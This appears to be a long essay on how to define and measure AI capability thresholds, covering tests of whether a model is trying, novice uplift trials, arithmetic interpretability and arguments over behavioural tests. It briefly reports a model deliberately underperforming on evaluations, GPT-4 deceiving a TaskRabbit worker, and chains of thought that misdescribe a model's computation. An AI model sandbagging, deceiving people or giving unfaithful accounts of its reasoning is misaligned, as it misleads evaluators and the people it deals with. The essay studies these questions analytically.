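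They propose a behavioural test for this kind of trying. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter to X. In their example, a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. The table shows the test applied to that answer with no special instruction and with two instructions that could produce 57 by coincidence.

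| Instruction before the question | Replace 23 with 24 | Write "plus" instead of "+" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changes, to 58 if the model adds correctly | Stays at 57 | The model is trying to add |
| Output 57 whatever the question | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | Fails the first condition |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | Fails the second condition |

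Ruling out random answers takes more than one trial. If the model picked at random, with equal probability, from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it would still answer 57 after a single rewording one time in eleven, but it would answer 57 after all three of three separate rewordings only one time in 1,331.

The evaluator can test a rival explanation in the same way. If the model is just repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 62 should change the answer to 62, and replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference. Researchers use the same logic when they alter test questions to catch memorised answers.

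A model can also attempt a task and fail. If it answered 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, and gave the same answers when the questions were reworded, it would be attempting addition and getting it wrong.

To measure an ability, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and calculates how often the rest succeeded. The model has the ability if that rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions. For example, suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions about attacking software and answers 540 of the other 600 correctly. Its raw score is 54%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The 90% figure is the better guide to what someone who stole the model could do with it after training away its refusals.

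The discarding step could also let evaluators choose the result they want. A developer hoping for a low score could dismiss correct answers as coincidences, and it may be unclear whether wrong answers are genuine attempts, particularly if the model is deliberately underperforming. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that evaluators register in advance how they will test whether the model is trying. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a broad ability from a few attempts on a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evaluators with such limited evidence might need to examine the model's internal states.

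### Refusals and the limits of the test

Harding and Sharadin's analysis explains why Anthropic's 2023 policy could reasonably ignore refusals when deciding what a model could do. Training on human preferences makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks, but for most abilities it doesn't seem to change how well the model does when it tries. Harding and Sharadin point out that this training changes the network relatively little and that further training easily undoes it. Asking a model to write out its steps, by contrast, raises its chance of success when it tries.

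Their account has trouble with perfect refusal training. Suppose training ensures that a model would never attempt a task, even if a skilled attacker chose the prompt. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One solution they consider is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a text model, they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce the relevant text.

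Further training complicates this because Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained network as a different model. But if a small amount of training brings out an ability, they count that as indirect evidence that the original model had it. They also suggest that the computing power needed for this training might measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Anthropic's old 1% rule for elicitation limited much the same quantity.

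Harding and Sharadin admit that their behavioural test can't separate two abilities that never differ in behaviour under any background conditions. Their example is "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. The test also requires changes that don't matter to the task, and some tasks may not allow any. In translation, for instance, nearly any change to the source text matters. An evaluator also may not know how much rewording is enough to avoid a memorised answer.

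They don't conclude that only behaviour counts, because their definition depends on the best explanation of a model's output. Behaviour may be consistent with several explanations, so evaluators may have to look inside the network to choose among them. Learning that Kevin had seen the vases before would change what his score meant, even if nobody had yet shown him a new vase.

### Success over a range and functions inside the network

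Other definitions of a capability don't refer to trying. One defines it as success over a stated set of inputs, written f|_A ≈ g, which means that the model f closely matches the function g on every input in the set A. For example, g could be addition and A could be all pairs of two-digit numbers. The advantage is that anyone claiming a capability must specify which inputs it covers. But evaluators can usually test only a sample of A, so they need a statistical or mathematical reason to trust the model on the rest.

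Another definition of a capability is a function that some part of the network computes. By this definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit, or connected group of components, that performs addition, even if that circuit is inactive. This suits people who worry about what further training could bring out of a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small real case in networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Such a network can form a general circuit for the task while memorised answers still interfere with it, and its scores on new problems improve only after later training removes the memorised answers.

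At that stage, the network has the ability if the definition requires a circuit, but not if the definition requires success on all inputs. A system that sends every sum to a calculator meets the second definition but may not meet the first, because its network needn't contain a circuit that adds.

Neither definition requires reasoning. A stored table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers computes addition over that range, as a general algorithm does, because both give the right output for every input. Someone who wants a threshold to depend on reasoning would also have to specify how the network computes the function.

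### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A good score is useful only if the test measures the ability in question, a property called construct validity. Kevin's skill with Yuan vases would be evidence of his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks for language models, warns that weak links between tests and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poor policy.

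Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and part of their disagreement resembles the debate over whether capability thresholds should depend on mechanism. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists in the person or model and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026) discusses this account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and thinks it is too strict for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing the Golden Gate Bridge or doing addition, but haven't convincingly traced complex abilities such as reasoning to structures inside the network.

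Freiesleben prefers to define an ability by its network of relations to tasks and other abilities. A test of reasoning might combine number sequences, logical arguments and planning problems. Its scores should rise and fall with scores for working memory, which theory links to reasoning, but not with scores for unrelated abilities. If a model did very well on the reasoning test and very badly on working memory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the test before revising the theory. The theory might still be wrong, since it comes from research on people.

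Under this approach, the word "reasoning" need not describe any internal process. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), for example, includes reasoning among fourteen capability domains but explicitly makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

The pattern of a system's successes and failures can also reveal more about its abilities than its total score. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It might have poor memory, poor navigation or no grasp that hidden objects still exist. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the third explanation becomes more likely. When the researchers applied their method to 68 programs from a competition, some in the middle of the range differed noticeably in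 their underlying abilities.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of each question in 63 tasks on 18 scales and estimates the levels of 15 language models on the same scales. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. One scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. The method predicted success on new tasks better than the alternatives tested. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks measure things besides what they are meant to measure.

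A hacking threshold could use profiles like these. An evaluator could rate each target by how unusual it is and how many steps it requires, then estimate how well a model would do on targets outside the test. This would let the evaluator tell the invented models Deriver and Reciter apart without examining their networks.

### A memorised weapon protocol

Suppose a model's training data contains a working protocol for a dangerous pathogen, and the model reproduces it word for word. When an evaluator asks about a related pathogen, or says that one ingredient is unavailable, the model gives useless advice. By Harding and Sharadin's standards, the successful answer is no evidence of a general ability to design or troubleshoot such protocols, but it still gives a working protocol to a person who wanted that particular one.

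Their account allows for this by distinguishing general abilities from abilities in a particular setting. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had already seen, even though he couldn't detect forgeries in general. Likewise, a model with memorised answers has the ability in a setting where it has already seen every question.

An attacker can choose the setting, which is a problem for safety. Someone planning to release a pathogen doesn't need a model that can help with every pathogen, and can keep asking until one answer works. Proof that the model lacks the general ability would reassure an evaluator worried about novel weapons much more than one worried about known weapons.

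Reciting the protocol might still add little risk. If the same text appears in an ordinary textbook, the model saves its user some searching. If the source is obscure, or its publisher has withdrawn it, the model could supply something the user would never have found. The model recalls text in the same way in both cases, so the difference in danger comes from what the user could have found without it.

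Safeguards can depend on the setting too. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would leave the model's general ability intact but remove it from the deployed product. The developer would still have reason to guard the weights, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

### What the model can do and what a person can do with it

Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model. The second could be true even if the first is false, because the person might supply whatever the model lacks. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish testing a system's capabilities from measuring its effects on human users.

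Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little laboratory experience difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models.

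*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models helped many people get further through the steps. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

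Some of the shortfall came from the models, which often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and some from the hands-on skill the work required. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures are poor estimates of what people can do with current models.

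For misuse, a threshold should track what people can do with a model, because the harm comes from what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI already define their lower weapons thresholds this way. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

A trial measures what particular people can do with a model at a particular time, and users may learn to get more from the same model later. If a model does much better alone than with a novice, the developer should treat its solo score as a warning about what later users could achieve. The solo score isn't an upper limit, because a knowledgeable user might correct the model's mistakes and accomplish something neither could do alone. It also doesn't show that a user could carry out the physical work.

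User trials can't show whether a model crosses a threshold for attacks it carries out without human intervention. The ability to carry out these attacks belongs to the network together with its tools, and the same network might cross the threshold with one set of tools but not another. A policy therefore needs to state which tools evaluators should supply, including any that an attacker could add later.

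## Reasoning and pattern matching inside a model

A threshold that counted only reasoning would need a way to tell reasoning from pattern matching inside a network. The difference is clear in principle, since only reasoning carries over to new cases. But when researchers have looked inside language models, they have mostly found mechanisms that fit neither description well, even for a task as simple as adding two numbers.

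### From a stored table to a general method

The crudest way to add is to look up the answer in a table, which only works for sums the table contains. A looser version finds a similar stored example and adjusts it. Given 47 + 38, it might start from a stored 47 + 40 = 87 and subtract 2. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks language models do something similar, which he calls "approximate retrieval". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, explains that such a model can piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data, even if it never saw the exact question, and so pass a test without having the broader ability the test is meant to measure.

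A collection of shortcuts can go further. One might give the last digit of the answer and another its rough size, and together they might be enough to determine the answer. A general algorithm, such as column addition with carrying, works for numbers of any length as long as there is room for the steps.

Further along this range, a system needs to store less for each problem it can solve, and it can handle problems less like those it has already encountered. There is no obvious point where pattern matching ends and reasoning begins. Column addition, for example, relies on a memorised table of the hundred sums of two single digits. We still say that people who use this method can add, even though they look something up at every step.

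### Block's machine

The best-known argument that mechanism matters to intelligence uses a lookup table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell them apart. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed during an hour-long test and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

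Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compared it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. This doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do, because Block ruled out one kind of process and left open how many others would count.

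Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block estimated that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller version stores a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, the tree still needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches. Block answered that he was making a point about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

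A real model with a trillion parameters can't store close to 10^750 prepared replies. If it answers sensibly in even a tiny fraction of possible conversations, it must be using methods that each cover many cases, whether shortcuts, algorithms or both. It may still have memorised particular passages, including dangerous ones.

Philosophers have also disputed Block's verdict. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that nobody would have to write the replies by hand, because an automatic process could convert an intelligent program into an equivalent table. He saw no reason to deny the table whatever mental states the original program had. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

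A capability threshold doesn't have to settle this dispute. If the stored replies included working instructions for a weapon, an hour with the machine would help a user as much as an hour with an expert who gave the same replies. In another of Block's examples, which doesn't need the impossible table, a computer calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to make a robot do whatever that person would do in any situation. Block thought this computer arguably wasn't intelligent either. A robot that copied a skilled virologist in this way would be as dangerous as the virologist.

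One reassuring limit is that the table could describe a new weapon only if its makers, or some process they ran, had already designed it.

### How language models add

Arithmetic suits interpretability research because a model could do it in several ways and anyone can check the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models learn a robust method for arithmetic or memorise the sums in their training data. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, a small, openly released model from Meta. While a model solved a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the model's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of its success.

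Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely as the output. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the inputs. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Roughly, a candidate answer r to a problem x gets the score

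score(r) = Σ aᵢ(x) × vᵢ(r),

where aᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron i responds to the problem and vᵢ(r) is how much that neuron favours r.

A simplified example shows how weak rules can combine to produce a precise answer. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that favours numbers ending in 8 cuts these to 158, 168 and 178. A rule that favours numbers with a remainder of 4 after division by 7 leaves only 158, the correct answer.

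When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29%, from 95%. The other rules still pushed towards the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that it was neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

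Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, mention one of several rival accounts of how language models do arithmetic, in which separate pathways handle the coarse and the fine detail of a number. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 this way. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Each pathway is only a partial shortcut, but the combination needn't be a guess, because the last digit determines the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

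Other researchers have found something closer to an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) presents evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The network treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same adding components for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

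These components represent a number n as an angle of 2πn/T on each of several circles, where T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 14 and 24 have the same angle, so that circle records only the last digit. The circle with T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even. To add two numbers, the network in effect adds their angles on each circle, and the resulting angles together identify the sum.

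The model relies mostly on just 28 neurons in one layer to do addition. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

Individually, many of the 28 neurons look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. One, for example, responds when both inputs are even. But together they carry out a systematic method that works for four different kinds of question. Whether the model adds with shortcuts or with an algorithm may therefore depend partly on whether the researcher describes single neurons or the whole group.

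The method still has gaps. The model answers 82% of month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, yet it can't do explicit remainder arithmetic with 12, which is what those questions amount to. It also fails on longer intervals, such as twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant activity from failed month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model produced the correct sum (30 in the October example) 63% of the time. The model had often done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month.

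Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the same calculation appears as symbols, a word problem or computer code. In three Llama-3 models, they found a small set of neurons used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They concluded that a model that fails in one format usually has the neurons it needs but doesn't activate them properly. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because the successful attempt may already have produced the answer by the point at which its activity was copied, and the copying could simply have transferred that answer.

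A mechanism can also explain why an ability stops where it does. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model that adds two numbers well. On problems with three numbers, its accuracy never exceeded 12%. In 62% of those problems, the researchers found too little information about the inputs at the position where the network produces its answer. An evaluator who knew this would have good reason to expect failure with four numbers too, without testing it.

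Even this detailed work can't fully identify a model's method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that its techniques don't rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in one model. The experiments on addition also used fairly small models that had to answer in a single step, whereas the strongest current models write at length before they answer.

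### Written reasoning

Many models write out steps before answering, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It may not be an accurate record of the model's reasoning. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but the network had not computed the sum that way.

In 2025, Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of reasoning traces matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the group trained a model on a formal reasoning task, replacing the correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones. The model's performance didn't drop, although bad steps should make a model worse if it learns to solve such problems by following the steps in the traces. The group also found that a model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid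 steps before reaching a correct solution.

Other groups have found much the same. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps leading open models wrote on benchmark mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. The team could cut half the steps with little loss of accuracy.

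Kambhampati compares a model's chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. The words don't have to describe a line of thought if they make the model more likely to retrieve something useful. But each additional word or dot gives the network another round of computation, which could help a model that was reasoning internally as much as one that was retrieving. The experiments are good evidence against treating the text as a transcript of the model's reasoning, so a muddled chain of thought is poor evidence that a model can't reason.

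Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is scornful of the critical papers from 2025. He was replying to Apple researchers who had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck called that result wrong, blamed it on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right about accuracy, but his reply doesn't address the finding that wrong reasoning traces work as well as correct ones. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought.

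Mitchell's group looked for right answers that models had reached for the wrong reasons. It gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The solvers had to produce the new grid and state the rule. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other 30% of cases, their rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. This suggests that the models often used shortcuts, but a stated rule is also written output, and a model might have applied the intended rule and described it badly.

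### A proof with no answer to copy

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. For example, three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit, which gives three such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n and is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. The model showed that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

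The model can't have memorised the answer or seen it in leaked test questions, because nobody had found it in eighty years. But that doesn't show how the model found the proof. It would have seen many techniques and proofs in training, and may have combined them by a process closer to retrieval than to deduction. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned as a person would, without software to check its steps, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Even the original text would have been uncertain evidence about the computation behind it.

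Kambhampati acknowledges what models have achieved ("We are in wondrous times"). He thinks a model can learn from enough examples of what reasoning steps look like to put together a plausible result, which someone can then verify. This would explain why models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming, where results can be checked and training can reward the correct ones.

He may be right. But if stitching examples together can settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1946, it isn't limited to working near the training data in any sense that should reassure us. Even if we call it retrieval, we should expect it to produce new results.

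Hacking resembles mathematics in this respect, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, and a model can usually try again at once. Feedback from laboratory biology is much slower and harder to interpret. So if Kambhampati's account is correct, a model could go well beyond known cyberattacks without reasoning in his sense, and it might do so before it could design a new pathogen.

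### Could a rule use the distinction?

Critics of the term "pattern matching" say it explains very little, and the work on addition supports them. The term could cover both a table that fails on every new sum and the 28 neurons that add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. "Reasoning" is no better as an explanation. In 1976 McDermott warned programmers against naming part of a program something like UNDERSTAND and then assuming that it understood something. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything. Mitchell also points to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structure, which works very well using statistical associations that nobody understands.

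People who think that failures reveal a lack of understanding also have a point. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them in new situations. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's trouble with remainders suggests that it lacks a general grasp of them. But it's hard to conclude more from failures alone, because wrong answers to the month questions often followed a correct sum.

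The view that reasoning and pattern matching lie on a continuum fits the evidence best. Kambhampati himself places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle", though closer to pattern matching, and Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics in almost the same words. People who hold this view can still say that one mechanism is more general than another, but they don't expect every mechanism to count clearly as either reasoning or pattern matching.

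A legal or company threshold based on mechanism would need a clear line between reasoning and pattern matching. Two competent evaluators could examine the same 28 neurons, and one could report a set of heuristics while the other reported an algorithm for addition. Both reports would be accurate, and a developer that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards would prefer the one that described heuristics.

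Narrower claims about mechanism are more usable. An evaluator can compare a model's output with its training data to see whether the model copied a protocol, or switch off a group of neurons to see which tasks depend on them. But each finding covers only one task, and finding the neurons behind a skill as complex as planning a cyberattack would be far harder than finding the ones that add 6 to 8.

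## The argument that only behaviour should count

If two competent evaluators can examine the same 28 neurons and disagree about whether they amount to reasoning, a policy might do better to leave mechanism out altogether. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that thresholds exist to prevent comes from what a model does, or from what it helps people do.
2. Two models that behave alike in all relevant conditions cause the same harm.
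3. Tests tell evaluators enough about how a model behaves in those conditions.
4. So mechanism should not count towards a threshold.

Few people would dispute that the harm comes from what a model does. A network that never runs hurts nobody, however sophisticated its circuits. People might care about a model's internals for other reasons, such as curiosity about language or concern that the model could suffer, but a threshold for biological weapons serves neither purpose. "What a model does" has to include what a thief could make the model do, and what an agent (a model that acts through tools) does inside the company that built it.

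The claim about equal harm is nearly trivial, because a network affects the world only through its outputs. If two models give the same outputs to the same people and computers, at the same speed and price, the consequences are the same, even if one of the models is Block's impossible machine of stored conversations. Speed and price matter because an attack that costs $10 per attempt is a different threat from one that costs $10,000.

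But "all relevant conditions" includes next year's software, users who are cleverer than the testers, and copies of the model that someone has retrained. The later version of Reciter solved as many of the new hacking tasks as Deriver, but it might fall behind once software companies adopted a new kind of defence. In that case the two models never behaved alike in all relevant conditions, and the evaluators hadn't tested the condition in which they differed. The claim about equal harm holds only because it covers conditions that nobody has tested, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that tests are informative enough.

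How much that matters depends on what "count" means in the conclusion. The two claims about harm are enough to support defining thresholds by behaviour. Arguing that evaluators should also ignore mechanism as evidence requires the claim about tests, because it would be odd to refuse to look inside the network if doing so could settle a doubt that a test had left.

### The worry that people see minds everywhere

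One old objection to behavioural tests is that testers may be too ready to see a mind in a machine, and so be more impressed by a good performance than they should be. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that fooled people into thinking it was a therapist. People formed attachments to it even when they knew it was artificial.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this objection in 2020 against the idea that language models understand language. They imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that listens in on two people's messages until it can answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, which is mostly social and only has to be coherent. It struggles when the conversation turns to a coconut catapult or an encounter with a bear, because it has never connected words with the things they refer to. Philosophers call this connection symbol grounding.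 Bender and Koller thought that language models lacked it too, and that their fluent text was therefore no sign of understanding.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a similar complaint in 2018 about a DeepMind program that had learned to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A widely shared video credited the program with realising that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best tactic. Marcus replied that the program had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was. He said it had learned what to do in particular situations, and that slightly altered versions of such games showed how superficial this learning was. He blamed the way neural networks represent information, which he thought was too flat to capture rules with a nested structure.

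A similar dispute has arisen in safety testing. METR's team reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-4 had needed vigorous prompting and a lot of help, which left little support for the claim that it had deceived anyone on its own initiative.

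The critics fear false alarms. Evaluators might flag a model that is too limited to threaten anyone, and developers might then hold back a useful tool or neglect harms that models already cause.

Much of this criticism does not apply to a behavioural threshold. Bender and Koller deny that models understand, but a memorised weapon protocol is dangerous whether or not the model understands it. Marcus's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a superficial solution may fail on the next target, and if it does, the test score overstates the danger.

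### Rushing's reply

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, found that these objections share the rule that a behavioural test is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless some theoretical reason, such as symbol grounding, connects the two. He then expressed the rule in terms of probabilities and showed that following it leads to an absurd belief.

In its crudest form, the rule would be that success never counts as evidence for an ability, while failure always counts against it. Nobody can consistently hold that view, because a person's estimate before a test must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have afterwards. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability and that it is equally likely to pass or fail. If a failure would lower the evaluator's estimate to 10%, a pass must raise it to 50%.

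Rushing therefore worked with a fairer version. Let H be the hypothesis that a model has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the theoretical feature. P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. The rule then amounts to four conditions:

- P(H|E) = P(H). Taken alone, a pass doesn't change the probability that the model has the ability.
- P(H|E, A) > P(H|A). In a model with the feature, a pass counts in favour of the ability.
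- P(H|not E, not A) < P(H|not A). In a model without the feature, a failure counts against it.
- P(H|E, A) > P(H|E). Among models that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability.

Rushing uses these to derive P(A|not E) > P(A|E), which means that a model that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes.

The proof starts by restating the conditions. If a pass leaves the probability of H unchanged, so does a failure, which means that P(H|E) = P(H|not E). Next, P(H|A) is an average of P(H|E, A) and P(H|not E, A), so if P(H|E, A) is above that average it must also be above P(H|not E, A). The same reasoning applies to the last two conditions, and the result is three inequalities:

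P(H|E, A) > P(H|not E, A)

P(H|E, not A) > P(H|not E, not A)

P(H|E, A) > P(H|E, not A)

Rushing finishes by supposing that the conclusion is false and deriving a contradiction. A more direct route is to split the difference between models that pass and models that fail into three parts. Write x for P(A|E) and y for P(A|not E). Then

P(H|E) = x × P(H|E, A) + (1 − x) × P(H|E, not A)

P(H|not E) = y × P(H|not E, A) + (1 − y) × P(H|not E, not A)

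Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

P(H|E) − P(H|not E) = (x − y) × [P(H|E, A) − P(H|E, not A)]
 + y × [P(H|E, A) − P(H|not E, A)]
 + (1 − y) × [P(H|E, not A) − P(H|not E, not A)]

The three inequalities make every square bracket positive. Since y and 1 − y are never negative and can't both be zero, the terms they multiply add up to more than zero. But the left side is zero, because passing and failing leave H equally probable. So the term with (x − y) must be negative, which means x is smaller than y, as required.

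Invented numbers show how this happens. Let P(H|E, A) = 0.8, P(H|E, not A) = 0.4, P(H|not E, A) = 0.7 and P(H|not E, not A) = 0.3. Let P(A|E) = 0.25 and P(A|not E) = 0.5. If 1,000 models take the test and half pass, the counts are as follows.

| | 500 models that pass | 500 models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 125, of which 100 have the ability | 250, of which 175 have the ability |
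| Without the feature | 375, of which 150 have the ability | 250, of which 75 have the ability |
| Total with the ability | 250 | 250 |

Half of the models that pass the test have the ability, and so do half of those that fail, so the test result alone gives no information about the ability, as the rule requires. But among models with the feature, 80% of those that pass have the ability, compared with 70% of those that fail. Among models without the feature, the figures are 40% and 30%. The totals are equal only because the feature, which is associated with the ability, is half as common among the models that pass.

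Rushing uses a trash can as an illustration. On this reasoning, its failure to answer our questions should make us think it more likely to have symbol grounding, and an undergraduate's good answers should make us think the undergraduate less likely to have it. The critics don't believe this. They think that grounding helps to produce understanding, which helps to produce sensible answers. If so, sensible answers must be some evidence of grounding.

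The rule goes wrong because it treats the test result and the ability like two separate coin tosses. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but once we hear the bell and see one coin land tails, we know the other landed heads. The rule likewise treats test results and abilities as unconnected until we learn about the feature. That would make sense if they were independent causes of the feature, but nobody thinks they are.

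Rushing considers whether the critics could keep the rule by reversing each of the other conditions in turn, and each reversal is worse. For example, if a failure by a model without the feature counted in favour of the ability, a table that couldn't answer questions would gain credit for linguistic competence. He concludes that the critics have to give up the claim that a pass on its own is no evidence.

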